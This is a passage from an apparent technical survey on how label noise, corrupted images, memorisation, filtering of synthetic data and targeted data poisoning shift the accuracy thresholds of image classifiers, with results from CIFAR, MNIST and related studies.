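Human annotators make both kinds of error. To study these errors, Wei, Zhu and colleagues (*Learning with Noisy Labels Revisited*, 2021) paid Amazon Mechanical Turk workers to relabel the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10, with three workers for each image. The correct labels were already available, so the researchers could count the mistakes.

A single worker's label was wrong for about 18% of the images. Taking the majority vote of three workers' labels reduced this to 9%. The team also built a deliberately bad version by choosing a wrong label wherever at least one worker had given one, which made 40.2% of the labels wrong. For CIFAR-100, one worker labelled each image, and 40.2% of the labels were also wrong.

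All of these rates are below 50%, the lowest threshold for random errors when the classes don't overlap. A network with enough data would hardly suffer from human mistakes if they had nothing to do with the picture and every class were equally hard, but the mistakes are far from even. Workers confused trucks and cars in 25% to 30% of cases, far more often than other pairs. In CIFAR-100, they usually mislabelled a class as one of fewer than four others, such as "boy" as "baby", "girl" or "man". About 20% of snakes and worms had each other's labels. On average, errors towards a few similar classes were frequent, and a low rate of errors was spread over the rest.

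The most common label was wrong in three of the CIFAR-100 classes: pine trees, shrews and streetcars. More than half of the labels in these classes must therefore have been wrong, compared with 40% across the whole dataset. A network that learns the most common label would get most of these images wrong while still doing well on other classes. As annotators become less careful, more classes would pass their own thresholds, each at a different overall noise level, so average accuracy would decline gradually even if each class failed abruptly.

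The error counts for CIFAR-10 suggest that mistakes also cluster on particular images. If each worker had the same 17.7% chance of mislabelling any image, 44% of the images would have at least one wrong label, but only 40.2% did. The majority vote would be wrong for at most 8.3% of the images, but it was wrong for 9.0%. Both differences would be expected if workers tended to mislabel the same images. Some of this clustering could arise because certain classes are harder to label than others. But Wei and colleagues compared the error patterns of different groups of images with a statistical test and concluded that the errors depend on the individual image as well as its class.

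They also compared how training methods perform on human and artificial errors, and found consistent gaps. They describe the human errors as a new challenge for methods developed on artificial noise. In their data, human mistakes fall between random errors and Drory's mislabelled clusters. People are more likely to mislabel a blurred truck than a clear one, so their errors should mostly fall on ambiguous images, which is the milder kind of error in the experiments by Oyen and colleagues. A systematic misunderstanding, such as that of the annotator who thinks poodles are cats, would be closer to the linear rule.

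### Wrong pictures from web searches

The makers of many large datasets use no annotators. They search the web for a class name and accept whatever pictures come back. In *Beyond Synthetic Noise*, Jiang, Huang and colleagues (2019) built the first collection in which experimenters can set the share of wrong labels that come from web search. They gathered pictures through Google image search and had three to five people check each one, collecting about 800,000 judgements on 212,588 pictures. They found 54,400 wrongly labelled pictures for Mini-ImageNet, which has 100 classes of small photographs, and 12,629 for Stanford Cars, which has 196 models of car. They used these to replace ten different shares of the correct training pictures, from 0 to 80%.

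Jiang and colleagues keep the label "dog" and replace the picture with something else that a search for dogs turned up, whereas ordinary experiments on label noise leave the picture alone and change its label to, say, "cat". They point out that the replacement pictures look more like correct ones than randomly mislabeled pictures do. Many also show things outside the list of classes, such as a dog-shaped toy in a dataset with no class for toys.

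The damage should grow differently when the mislabelled pictures look unlike the test images. A toy labelled "dog" cannot outweigh the correct label of a test image unless that image looks like a toy. Errors of this kind have no obvious threshold at 50% or 90%, but they leave fewer correct pictures to learn from. With 50,000 training pictures and 100 classes, an 80% error rate leaves about 100 correct pictures per class out of 500.

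An earlier experiment by Rolnick and colleagues supports this reasoning. They diluted CIFAR-10 with three kinds of randomly labelled images and trained a six-layer convolutional network on each mixture. Images from CIFAR-100, most of which show other kinds of objects, lowered accuracy only about half as much as mislabelled images from CIFAR-10. Images of pure static did not lower it at all, however many the researchers added. But a search engine's mistakes are more systematic than these random labels, and a toy that looks very like a dog could still blur the boundary between dogs and some other class.

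The early finding that networks are robust to massive label noise therefore holds for a narrower range of errors than the paper's title suggests. Rolnick and colleagues limited it to errors that are not adversarial, and in their experiments the wrong label never depended on the image. Later researchers showed that robustness is much weaker when it does. Most of these experiments, including those of Rolnick, Drory and Oyen, train a network on a single image collection. A model already trained on billions of other pictures might resist wrong labels better, because it can recognise a poodle as a dog before it sees the wrong label, but these experiments do not test that.

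### Corrupted images with correct labels

Noise can also damage the images and leave the labels intact. In *Neural networks become centroid classifiers when trained on heavily corrupted inputs*, Tahmassebpur, Bhuiyan and colleagues (2026) gave each pixel of every training image a probability p of being replaced with a random shade of grey. Changing p changes the share of each image that is lost. The usual corrupted fraction ε is 100% for any noticeable p, because every image is damaged.

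They trained networks with three hidden layers of 128 units on about 54,000 images each from MNIST, Fashion-MNIST (pictures of clothes) and KMNIST (handwritten Japanese characters). All three collections have ten classes, so guessing gives 10% accuracy. With 75% of the pixels in the training images replaced, people can hardly recognise the pictures, but the networks still correctly classified 80% to 90% of clean images from MNIST and 70% to 80% from the other two collections. At 80% replacement, accuracy was still around 70% or better on all three. It approached 10% only when nearly every pixel was random.

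One might expect the networks to have learned some clever way of removing noise. Tahmassebpur and colleagues show that, at very high noise levels, they do something much simpler. Averaging thousands of damaged sevens gives a faint seven on a grey background, because the random pixels average out to the same grey for every digit. The network in effect compares a test image with the average image of each class. For class i, the score is

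S<sub>i</sub> = (1/d) × Σ<sub>k</sub> x<sub>k</sub>(m<sub>ik</sub> − m<sub>k</sub>),

where d is the number of pixels, x<sub>k</sub> is the value of pixel k in the test image, m<sub>ik</sub> is its average over the clean training images of class i, and m<sub>k</sub> is its average over all classes. The class with the highest score wins. Statisticians call this a centroid classifier.

The proof covers networks of infinite width, whose training reduces to a form of regression that mathematicians can solve exactly. Near p = 100%, the network's output for each class is a constant, plus a term proportional to (1−p) × (N/C) × S<sub>i</sub>, plus random error proportional to √(N/(Cd)). Here N is the number of training images and C the number of classes. The depth of the network and the type of noise change the constants but not the rule. Squaring the ratio of the second term to the third gives a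 signal-to-noise ratio that grows in proportion to

(1−p)² × d × N/C.

If the share of surviving pixels falls from 10% to 5%, the network needs four times as many images per class to do equally well. The same inverse-square law holds for random labels, since both kinds of corruption shrink a signal that averaging can recover.

The researchers tested the formula on networks with 2,048 units per layer, using training sets of 1,000 to 4,000 MNIST images enlarged to different sizes, with 97% of the pixels replaced. The formula predicts that the signal-to-noise ratio rises with N × d along a line of slope 1 on a logarithmic plot, and the measured slope was 1.03. In a similar test on all three collections, the predicted accuracy matched the measured accuracy when p was above about 90%. Below that, the networks departed noticeably from the simple rule.

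According to the formula, accuracy near p = 100% depends on (1−p)√(dN/C), so with more images the final collapse should happen over a narrower range, ever closer to 100%. That would be a threshold in the strict sense, at the point where the pictures contain no information, similar to the limit of (K−1)/K for random labels. However, the approximation becomes less reliable for very large training sets, and the experiments with up to 4,000 images do not settle how the curve behaves in that limit.

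The accuracy figures may not hold for other pictures either. Tahmassebpur and colleagues stress that the centroid rule works well only if the average images of the classes differ enough. Digits and clothes are centred and seen from a standard angle, so their averages are easy to tell apart. Photographs of dogs and cats in all positions and colours would have much more similar averages, and a network trained on badly damaged versions would probably do much worse.

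Training on damaged images can help when the test images are damaged too. MNIST networks did best on damaged test images when they had trained on about the same level of damage. If the level at test time was unknown, replacing about 65% of the training pixels gave the best average performance over all levels.

All of this depends on noise that differs from pixel to pixel and from image to image. Blurring removes the same fine detail from every picture, so averaging cannot restore it. *On the Occurence of Critical Learning Periods in Neural Networks* (2025) compared the effects of blurring, coarse pixelation and random noise in training images at increasing strength. Accuracy fell further as each type of damage became stronger, but blurring and pixelation reduced accuracy more than random noise did.

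## How memorised errors and limited data shift or blur the threshold

The voting threshold for random labels assumes that a model pools the labels of many similar examples. Deep networks often have enough parameters to interpolate, which means fitting every training example separately, including those with wrong labels. If a picture of a dog is labelled "cat", an interpolating network outputs "cat" for that picture, whatever labels similar pictures have.

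The harm from memorised errors depends on how far they affect predictions on new pictures. If each error affects only its own training picture, the network still gives new pictures the plurality label. If the network instead acts like a one-nearest-neighbour classifier, clean accuracy is only 1−ε and the threshold disappears. Real networks usually fall between these two cases.

### Clean examples first, wrong labels later

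Networks tend to fit correct labels early in training and wrong ones later. Liu and co-workers (2020) gave an intuitive explanation for linear classifiers with two classes. *A Theoretical Analysis of Learning with Noisily Labeled Data* (Xu, Qian and colleagues, 2021) gives a more general explanation based on the first pass through the training data (the first epoch).

Their labels are +1 or −1, and a coin toss decides the label for a share γ of the examples. Half of those labels are right by luck, so ε = γ/2. During the first epoch the network meets every example for the first time and can't have memorised any of them. For an input with true label y and output f, training then minimises, on average,

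(1−γ) × ½(f − y)² + γ × ½f².

Labels assigned by coin toss average out to zero, so they only pull the model's output towards zero. If a fraction γ of the labels are random, the loss is lowest at f = (1−γ)y, which has the same sign as the true label y. With 60% random labels, the output for a +1 example is 0.4, so the model still classifies it correctly.

This argument fails from the second epoch on, because the network has already seen the examples. Xu and colleagues claim that further training continues to lower the test error when γ is below a certain threshold, and can raise it when γ is above the threshold. They call this a phase transition, but their theorem only gives a condition under which the error on clean labels stays low in later epochs. It does not show that the error rises when the condition fails. The condition also contains an unspecified constant, so it doesn't predict a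 noise rate that an experiment could check.

A later experiment gives little support for such a threshold. Wen, Teng and Zhang (2022), in *Benign Overfitting in Classification*, trained an 18-layer residual network on CIFAR-10 for 200 epochs, with between 10% and 60% of the labels flipped at random. At every noise level, validation accuracy rose and then fell dramatically, more sharply at higher noise. If long training is safe for this network below some noise rate, that rate must be under 10%.

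The obvious remedy is early stopping, ending training when accuracy on held-out data peaks. The held-out labels may be noisy too. Under symmetric noise below the voting threshold, the score on such labels still rises with clean accuracy, so on average it peaks at the right epoch. But the peak is much harder to see because the noise shrinks every difference in accuracy by the factor 1 − Kε/(K−1) from the voting argument. With ten classes and 80% wrong labels, a loss of 3.6 points in clean accuracy lowers the noisy score by only 0.4 points, while the sampling error of a score from 1,000 images is about 1.2 points. A small set of correct labels is much more useful for deciding when to stop.

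### Why knowing the noise rates does not prevent memorisation

Another remedy uses the transition matrix T from the first section. In forward correction, the network estimates the probability p<sub>i</sub> of each true class, and the loss for an example labelled j is

−log Σ<sub>i</sub> p<sub>i</sub>T<sub>ij</sub>.

With unlimited data, minimising this loss gives the correct probabilities for the true classes. In practice, cruder methods have often done better, and researchers mostly blamed the difficulty of estimating T.

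Feng, Zhi and colleagues (2026), in *Deconstructing the Failure of Ideal Noise Correction*, tested that explanation by giving the method the exact matrix. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 still peaked early, then fell as training continued until it was no better than without correction.

Suppose there are ten classes, 50% of the labels are wrong, and a picture of a dog is labelled "cat". If the network is certain that the picture is a dog, the loss is −log 0.056, or 2.9. If it is certain that the picture is a cat, the loss is −log 0.5, or 0.7. Even with the exact matrix, the loss for this picture is lowest when the network repeats the wrong label. "Dog" can become the better answer overall only if similar pictures have other labels and the network cannot fit each picture separately.

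Correction does slow the process down. Say the network currently gives "dog" a probability of 90%, "cat" 5% and the other classes 5% in total. Without correction, the gradient pushes the output for "cat" up with a force of 0.95. With correction, the force is

p<sub>cat</sub>T<sub>cat,cat</sub>/Σ<sub>i</sub>p<sub>i</sub>T<sub>i,cat</sub> − p<sub>cat</sub>,

which is about 0.27. This is less than a third as strong but has the same direction, and under symmetric noise below the voting threshold it never reverses.

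Feng, Zhi and colleagues also calculate the accuracy of a network that has memorised everything. Under symmetric noise it is approximately

(1−ε)(1−δ),

where δ is the average probability that a picture does not belong to its most likely class. To this approximation, correction makes no difference. However, the calculation assumes that the training set contains every possible input exactly once, so that each test picture has a memorised label of its own. Real test pictures are new, and a network's answer for them draws on many training examples.

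In *Selective Posterior Margin Regularization for Forward-Corrected Classification*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) gave forward correction the exact noise transition matrix and compared training for the full 200 epochs with early stopping.

| Dataset | Wrong labels | Limit for a complete memoriser (1−ε) | Accuracy, full training | Accuracy, early stopping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 50% | 50% | 89.1% | 90.0% |
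| CIFAR-10 | 80% | 20% | 68.4% | 72.0% |
| CIFAR-100 | 50% | 50% | 54.7% | 56.0% |
| CIFAR-100 | 80% | 20% | 24.9% | 27.8% |

On CIFAR-10, accuracy falls by at most 3.6 points late in training and ends far above the memoriser's line. The CIFAR-100 results are much closer to the line, but memorisation may not be the reason, since 80% noise leaves few correct labels per class.

It is unclear why the decline was so much milder here than in the other 2026 experiment. Feng, Zhi and colleagues deliberately left out the extra components that usually accompany such methods, which may have made memorisation easier. Zhang and colleagues may also have slightly underestimated the decline, because they chose one stopping epoch on CIFAR-10 with 60% noise and used it for every dataset.

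Their own method shows that long training does not have to end in such a decline. It uses the network's predictions and the matrix to identify labels that are probably wrong. With ten classes and 80% wrong labels, it rejects a label once the network assigns another class more than 2.25 times the label's probability. At 50% wrong labels, the ratio has to exceed nine. The method then raises the output for the favoured class, more strongly when no third class is close behind. On CIFAR-10 with 80% wrong labels, this raised accuracy after 200 epochs from 68.4% to 75.4%, which is better than early stopping.

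### What happens when a network cannot memorise

If memorisation removes the flat part of the damage curve, the flat part should return in a model that cannot memorise. Feng, Zhi and colleagues trained two such models, although their aim was to improve accuracy. Both start from a network that has already learned general visual features without labels, and both use forward correction and MixUp image blending. In one, they trained only the last layer, which has too few parameters to fit many individual errors, and in the other they trained the whole network.

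The table gives their results for CIFAR-10. The stated noise of 90% probably means that 90% of the labels were redrawn from all ten classes, and the second column converts every noise level on that assumption. The figure cannot mean that 90% of the labels were wrong, since with ten classes such labels would contain no information.

| Stated noise | Wrong labels | Ordinary training | Whole network retrained | Last layer only |
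|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 18% | 86.8% | 95.6% | 88.1% |
| 50% | 45% | 79.4% | 88.8% | 87.3% |
| 80% | 72% | 62.9% | 78.5% | 85.6% |
| 90% | 81% | 42.7% | 68.5% | 82.5% |

When only the last layer learns from the noisy labels, accuracy drops by less than six points as the share of wrong labels rises from 18% to 81%. This is close to the plateau expected from the voting argument below 90%. Retraining the whole network gives better results at low noise, but accuracy falls by 27 points over the same range. On CIFAR-100, accuracy falls from 60.5% to 44.1% between the lowest and highest noise when only the last layer is retrained, and from 73.1% to 16.2% when the whole network is.

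The drawback of the frozen features is lower accuracy when the noise is mild or uneven. On Clothing1M, a collection of clothing photographs with real labelling errors, the last-layer version reached 61.9% accuracy, compared with 69.0% for ordinary training.

Another test increased the number of noisy labels per picture from one to ten. The accuracy of forward correction rose steadily and approached that of an ideal method that is told which labels are correct. When every picture has ten labels, even a network that fits each picture separately has to combine the ten, which amounts to a vote.

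### A sharp boundary in signal strength

A model can fit every training label and still have low test error. Theorists call this benign overfitting, and they call overfitting harmful if it raises the test error. Cao, Chen and colleagues (2022) prove in *Benign Overfitting in Two-layer Convolutional Neural Networks* that a simple network can change abruptly between benign and harmful overfitting.

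Their artificial images consist of two patches. One patch contains a fixed pattern μ for one class and its negative, −μ, for the other. The second patch is random noise with standard deviation σ in each of its d pixels and has nothing to do with the class. A network can fit the training labels by learning the pattern. It can also do so by memorising the noise patches, which identify the training images as reliably as fingerprints but are useless for new images. The signal-to-noise ratio compares the length of the pattern with that of a typical noise patch:

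SNR = ‖μ‖/(σ√d).

During training, the two solutions race each other. All n images push the network's filters towards the same pattern, whereas each noise patch gets a push only from its own image. A filter responds to a positive input z with z<sup>q</sup>, where q is greater than 2, so a response grows faster the larger it already is, and an early lead becomes decisive. The time needed to learn the pattern is proportional to 1/‖μ‖<sup>q</sup>, and the time needed to memorise the noise is proportional to n/(σ√d)<sup>q</sup>. Memorising therefore takes longer by a factor of

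n × SNR<sup>q</sup>.

If this quantity is well above 1, the network learns the pattern and its test loss becomes very small. If it is well below 1, the network memorises the noise, and its test loss stays high even if it fits the training set well. With q = 3 and an SNR of 0.1, the boundary is at roughly 1,000 images. Halving the SNR raises the boundary to about 8,000.

"Well above" and "well below" leave out logarithmic factors, and Cao and colleagues leave open what happens between the two regimes. Their proof also applies only to extremely large images. For q = 3, the number of pixels must be at least of the order of n⁴, which is a trillion for 1,000 training images.

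More importantly, every label in this model is correct. The corrupted fraction is zero on both sides of the boundary, so the abrupt change is in signal strength and sample size, not in the share of bad data. Cao and colleagues remark that flipping some labels would not change their message, and a rough calculation supports them. Flipped images push against the pattern, so if a fraction ε of the labels is flipped, the net push shrinks by a factor of 1−2ε, and the boundary moves to about

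n(1−2ε) × SNR<sup>q</sup> = 1.

With 40% flipped labels, the network would need five times as many images. The boundary shifts steadily as the noise level ε grows, with no threshold until ε is close to 50%.

### Wider networks and harmful overfitting

Wen and colleagues first found that their 18-layer network could fit all of CIFAR-10 with its original labels and do no worse on new images. But when they trained a 50-layer network on ImageNet for 500 epochs instead of the usual 90, its validation loss went up. They suspected that label errors in ImageNet and too few spare parameters together caused the increase, since ImageNet has about a million images and residual networks have roughly ten million parameters.

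To test the idea mathematically, they studied a linear classifier on data from two bell-shaped clusters. They used the proportional limit, but with more parameters p than examples n, so the ratio r = p/n is greater than 1. Without wrong labels, the error of the interpolating classifier tends to zero as n grows. With a fraction ε of flipped labels, its error on clean labels stays above

min{0.023, x × e<sup>−1/x</sup>}, where x = ε/(cr)

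and c is an unknown constant. Stopping early avoids the problem, and the error then tends to zero despite the noise.

This lower bound is positive for every ε above zero and does not depend on n, so it contains no threshold. But it rises so steeply that it could easily look like one on a chart. Doubling the noise so that x goes from 0.1 to 0.2 multiplies the bound by about 300, from roughly five in a million to one in a thousand. The true error may rise more smoothly, since the theorem only limits it from below.

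The bound also gets smaller as r increases, which suggests that memorised errors should harm larger networks less. The team tested this by training 16-layer residual networks of different widths on CIFAR-10 with 20% of the labels flipped. Accuracy at the end of training rose with width, especially among the narrower networks, while the best accuracy during training stayed about the same. Memorisation therefore did less damage in the wider networks, so a damage curve measured at one width may not hold at another. The curve also depends on when training stops, because in some runs accuracy fell and then recovered as the network approached interpolation.

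Wen and colleagues acknowledge that it is unclear how the number of parameters in a linear model translates to a deep network. Even for linear models, the theory seems too optimistic in places. In their simulations with 40% flipped labels, interpolating classifiers overfitted consistently, although according to earlier theorems, overfitting should be benign when parameters greatly outnumber examples.

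### How limited data turns a jump into a slope

Too little data also blurs a model's threshold, even when the model memorises nothing. Theorists have worked out both the sharp and the blurred versions for synthetic data, whose labels come from another model.

*Beyond Model Collapse* (Feng, Dohmatob and colleagues, 2024) analyses a two-class linear classifier that learns only from such labels, a fraction ε of which are wrong. With a fixed number of inputs and unlimited data, the classifier's agreement with the best possible classifier drops from 100% to zero at ε = 50%, the usual two-class threshold.

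El Firdoussi, Seddik and colleagues (2024), in *Maximizing the Potential of Synthetic Data*, let the number of inputs p grow in proportion to the number of examples m. They use random matrix theory, which describes the average behaviour of large tables of random numbers. Accuracy then falls smoothly and passes through 50%, the level of random guessing, at the same critical ε. When the training procedure strongly penalises large coefficients, and the two class averages each lie one standard deviation from the midpoint between them, their formula simplifies to

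accuracy = Φ((1−2ε)/√((1−2ε)² + p/m)),

with Φ as in the formula for the median's bias. The table shows the result for different amounts of data. The best possible accuracy is 84%, because the classes overlap.

| Wrong labels | 1 example per input | 10 examples per input | 100 examples per input | 10,000 examples per input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 76% | 83% | 84% | 84% |
| 20% | 70% | 81% | 84% | 84% |
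| 40% | 58% | 70% | 81% | 84% |
| 45% | 54% | 62% | 76% | 84% |
| 49% | 51% | 53% | 58% | 81% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |

With one example per input, accuracy starts to fall with the first wrong labels and doesn't change sharply near 50% wrong labels. With 10,000 examples per input, accuracy is almost constant until 45% of labels are wrong, then drops sharply. The decline becomes noticeable once 1−2ε is about as small as √(p/m), where ε is the fraction of wrong labels. The number of examples needed therefore grows like 1/(1−2ε)², as it does for other learners with two classes.

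The drop becomes a genuine threshold if the dataset grows while the number of inputs stays fixed, because it then steepens without limit. If the number of inputs grows in proportion to the dataset, the curve stays smooth and keeps the same shape at every size. El Firdoussi and colleagues argue that the smooth curve is more realistic because real datasets are finite. In Huber regression, by contrast, this proportional limit creates a threshold that is absent from the classical analysis.

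### How filtering moves the critical level

People who train models on synthetic data often filter it first. Suppose a filter keeps a share φ of the correctly labelled examples and a share ρ of the wrongly labelled ones. Out of all the original examples, (1−ε)φ then remain with correct labels and ερ with wrong ones. The two groups are equally large when (1−ε)φ = ερ, which gives the critical corrupted fraction

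ε* = 1/(1 + ρ/φ).

Without a filter, φ and ρ are both 1 and the critical level ε* is 50%. A filter that keeps 90% of the correct labels and 30% of the wrong ones raises ε* to 75%. Because ε* depends only on the ratio of these two shares, a stricter filter that keeps 30% of the correct labels and 10% of the wrong ones gives the same ε*, but leaves a third as much data.

When 75% of the original labels are wrong, exactly half of those that pass the filter are wrong. The classifier therefore still fails when 50% of the labels it trains on are wrong, so it has not become more tolerant of errors.

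In the smooth version of the theory, filtering helps well below the critical level. Consider a filter that keeps 90% of correctly labelled examples and 30% of wrongly labelled ones, applied to data with ten examples per input. When 40% of the labels are wrong, the filter raises accuracy from 70% to 80%, even though it discards a third of the data. When 60% are wrong, it raises accuracy from 30% to 73%.

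Feng, Dohmatob and colleagues tried the formula on a harder task. They trained a transformer, the type of network behind language models, to calculate the eigenvalues of small matrices. About 20% of its answers were correct, meaning within 1% of the true value. They then trained new models on its answers after filtering out different shares of the wrong ones. Without filtering, a new model did worse than the original even with 10 million examples, 50 times as many as the original had needed. With all wrong answers removed, accuracy nearly doubled.

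New models overtook the original once the filter was good enough for ε* to reach about 65%. The researchers describe this as close to the original's error rate, where the theory places the transition, but the original's accuracy was 20%, so its error rate was 80%. One likely reason for the gap is that the formula assumes two classes, so all wrong labels for an input agree, whereas wrong eigenvalues can differ from one another and many are almost correct. The formula was better at ranking the filters, since a higher ε* went with higher accuracy at every dataset size.

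It also explained a surprising result with news summaries. Llama-2 wrote the summaries, and then either Llama-2 or the more capable Llama-3 chose which ones to train on. Llama-3 wrote better summaries, but its choices were about as useful as a random selection, while training on Llama-2's choices produced a model better than the original. The estimated ε* was also higher for Llama-2's choices. A filter raises the critical level only if it removes bad examples at a higher rate than good ones, and a model that is better at the task does not necessarily do that.

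## How much poisoned data it takes to reach a chosen bad model

Unlike a careless annotator, an attacker who adds bad examples on purpose may want a particular result, such as a set of parameters with which a classifier gets most digits wrong. In *Exploring the Limits of Model-Targeted Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks*, Lu, Kamath and Yu (2023) derive a formula for the minimum amount of bad data needed before ordinary training can produce exactly those parameters. They describe the change at that amount as a surprising phase transition.

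Their attacker adds poisoned examples without changing the clean ones, so they measure the amount of poisoned data as a poisoning ratio q, the number of poisoned examples per clean one. The poisoned fraction of the training set is q/(1+q).

### When the gradients of clean and bad data cancel

Training keeps changing the parameters until the average gradient of the loss is zero. Let w be the parameters that the attacker wants, g the average gradient of the clean data at w, and h the average gradient of the bad data. Training can come to rest at w only if

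g + qh = 0.

Lu and colleagues call w "poisoning reachable" if some set of bad examples satisfies this equation. The clean data push the parameters away from a bad w, and the bad data have to push back equally hard. With fewer bad examples, each one has to push harder, so if the loss function limits how hard one example can push, reaching w takes a minimum amount of bad data.

The logistic loss limits it in one direction. For a linear classifier with two classes, the loss on an example is log(1 + e<sup>−z</sup>), where the margin z is positive if w classifies the example correctly and grows with the model's confidence. Taking the dot product of the equation with w turns it into an equation between numbers,

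⟨w, g⟩ + q⟨w, h⟩ = 0,

in which each bad example contributes −z/(1 + e<sup>z</sup>) to ⟨w, h⟩. When ⟨w, g⟩ is positive, the clean data would shrink w and make the model less confident, so the bad examples must contribute a negative amount. Examples that w gets wrong have a negative z and contribute a positive amount, which makes matters worse for the attacker. Examples that w gets right help, but the loss is nearly flat where the model is already confident, so their contribution fades as z grows. It never falls below −0.2785. The attacker therefore needs a poisoning ratio of at least

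τ = max(⟨w, g⟩/0.2785, 0).

If ⟨w, g⟩ is 0.1, τ is 0.36, so the attacker has to add at least 36 bad examples for every 100 clean ones, which makes about 26% of the combined data bad. For linear classifiers whose inputs can take any value, Lu and colleagues also prove that any ratio of bad to clean examples above τ is enough.

Least squares regression has no minimum ratio of poisoned to clean data for reaching a chosen model. Its loss is ½(w·x − y)², and an example's gradient grows without limit as its response y moves away from the prediction w·x. Any positive ratio can therefore produce any chosen w. On artificial data, Lu and colleagues reached their target at every ratio they tried, and the poisoned points lay further from the clean ones when there were fewer of them. This matches the breakdown point of the mean, which a single extreme value can move arbitrarily far. The regression result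 is stronger because the attacker also chooses where the estimate ends up.

The result depends on responses being allowed to be arbitrarily large. If a system rejects responses outside the range −Y to Y, a bad example can contribute no less than −Y²/4, and the same argument gives a minimum ratio of 4⟨w, g⟩/Y². With Y = 1 and ⟨w, g⟩ = 0.1, the minimum ratio is 0.4, close to the value for logistic regression.

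### Why the condition is weaker for neural networks

The last layer of a neural network is a linear classifier on features computed by the earlier layers. Lu and colleagues apply their calculation to this layer alone. If its gradients cannot cancel, training cannot converge to the chosen parameters, so the condition is still necessary.

It is no longer sufficient, because the same bad examples also have to cancel the gradients in every earlier layer. Even if they do, training from a random start may not reach the chosen model, because a deep network's loss can have many points where the gradient is zero and training may stop at a different one. The logistic loss of a linear classifier doesn't have this problem, since any point where its gradient is zero is a global minimum.

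The constant 0.2785 in the formula is for two classes. For c classes it becomes W((c−1)/e), where Lambert's function W(a) is the solution x of xe<sup>x</sup> = a. This is about 1.1 for ten classes and 3.1 for two hundred, so the proven minimum is roughly 4 or 11 times lower than the two-class formula gives. Lu and colleagues still used the two-class value in their main experiments because they found it predicted the results much better. The τ of 1.15 that they report for logistic regression on ten digits is therefore an estimate, and the theorem rules out only ratios below about 0.29.

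### The harm comes long before the threshold

Lu and colleagues mostly generated their target parameters with a method that overwrites a trained model's parameters directly, without bad examples or retraining. They then ran an attack designed to make the gradients cancel and retrained each model from scratch on the mix of clean and poisoned data. The table shows the resulting drop in test accuracy, in percentage points. The last column shows the drop when the target parameters are copied straight into the model.

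| Model and dataset | Clean accuracy | τ (as corrupted fraction) | 2.9% bad | 9.1% bad | 50% bad | Bad data at τ | Target itself |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, MNIST | 92.4% | 1.15 (53%) | 23.0 | 63.8 | 67.0 | 69.7 | 70.9 |
| Fully connected network, MNIST | 98.0% | 2.48 (71%) | 6.1 | 9.8 | 12.1 | 19.1 | 20.0 |
| Convolutional network, MNIST | 99.1% | 0.98 (49%) | 9.6 | 20.1 | 23.8 | 23.8 | 24.8 |
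| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 95.0% | 1.29 (56%) | 13.7 | 16.4 | 18.3 | 20.0 | 21.7 |
| ResNet-34, TinyImageNet | 66.7% | 1.08 (52%) | 13.2 | 16.1 | 20.2 | 22.8 | 24.8 |

Accuracy losses come close to the target's when the dose reaches τ, as the theory suggests, but most of the harm occurs at much lower doses. Logistic regression loses 23 points at a ratio of 0.03 and 64 points at 0.1, which is nine tenths of the target's accuracy loss at less than a tenth of τ. The two residual networks reach more than half of the target's accuracy loss with only 2.9% bad data, and the rest builds up slowly. Accuracy does not change abruptly near τ in any row.

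The damage curve has no flat start either. In a separate test at a ratio of 0.008, logistic regression lost 8.3 points of accuracy. Accuracy falls by about 10 points per percentage point of bad data at first, by about 7 between 0.8% and 9%, and by less than 0.1 after that. The tested levels are too far apart to rule out a small jump between two of them, but overall each bad example does the most harm at the start, which is the reverse of a threshold.

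The theorem and the table are compatible because τ is the dose needed to reach one exact set of parameters, not the dose at which accuracy collapses. If there are too few bad data to cancel the clean gradient at w, training produces a compromise between the clean model and the target. When the target is very bad, that compromise can already be bad.

The threshold τ depends on how confident the target model is. Halving all the parameters of a linear classifier makes it less confident without changing its predictions, yet τ for the digits falls from 1.15 to 0.54. When Lu and colleagues targeted the halved parameters, the loss at 2.9% poisoned data rose from 23 to 44 points. As the parameters shrink towards zero, so does τ. For a linear classifier with unrestricted inputs, any positive poisoning ratio is therefore enough to reach a low-confidence model with the same wrong predictions, and the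 threshold only rules out more confident versions of that model.

The formula can also give a high threshold for a harmless target. In Lu and colleagues' example with three training points, the clean model has a τ of zero because training produces it without any bad data. Doubling that model's confidence raises τ to 0.67, although its predictions stay the same.

The paper's clearest example of a sharp fall in accuracy is a toy problem with two inputs, where accuracy dropped from 100% to 0% only once the ratio reached τ. The 200 examples form four tight clusters of 50. All the points in a cluster change class almost together, so accuracy can fall only in large steps, however the parameters change.

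All these losses also depend on the attack. With 2.9% bad data, ResNet-18 lost 13.7 points here but only 5.5 under an older method, and a better method might do more harm. Random label errors at the same level would do far less, because correct labels would still greatly outnumber wrong ones.

### What defences recover

One defence, Sever, removes as many training examples as the attacker added, choosing those with the most unusual gradients. For logistic regression on MNIST, it reduced the loss from 23 to 13 points when 2.9% of the data was poisoned, but only from 64 to 60 at 9.1% and from 67 to 65 at 50%.

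The attack in the table could use pixel values that do not occur in real images. Confining the bad images to the normal range was much simpler and worked better. When Lu and colleagues did this, the three losses fell to 11, 27 and 29 points without any other defence. Adding Sever recovered less than 2 more points. The curve for the restricted attack is lower but has the same shape, with a steep start and a long flat stretch.

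Deep Partition Aggregation (DPA) splits the training data into many parts, trains a separate model on each, and combines their predictions by vote, so a bad example can affect only one vote. At a poisoning ratio of 0.008, splitting the data into 1,200 parts reduced the accuracy lost to the attack from 8.3 to 4.7 points for logistic regression and from 2.8 to 1.7 points for the convolutional network. But training on such small parts also lowered the convolutional network's clean accuracy from 99.1% to 95.5%, a larger drop than the 2.8 points it lost to the attack without DPA.

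### The error that no learner can avoid

Kearns and Li's limit, which Angluin and Laird contrasted with random label noise, concerns harm directly. It applies to malicious noise, where chance decides which examples are bad and the adversary decides what they contain. In its exact form, no learner can guarantee an error below t if the corrupted fraction is at least

ε = t/(1+t).

Diochnos (2026), in *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise*, uses this limit to illustrate the general technique of making two different truths produce the same data. Suppose two rules agree everywhere except on one input, which accounts for 10% of cases, so t is 10% and the critical ε is 9.1%. Out of 1,000 training examples, about 909 are clean, and about 91 of those show the disputed input with its true label. The adversary uses its 91 examples to show the same input with the opposite label. The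 two labels are now equally common whichever rule is true, so no amount of data can reveal which one is. A learner that picks one label for that input is wrong on 10% of cases if the other rule is true.

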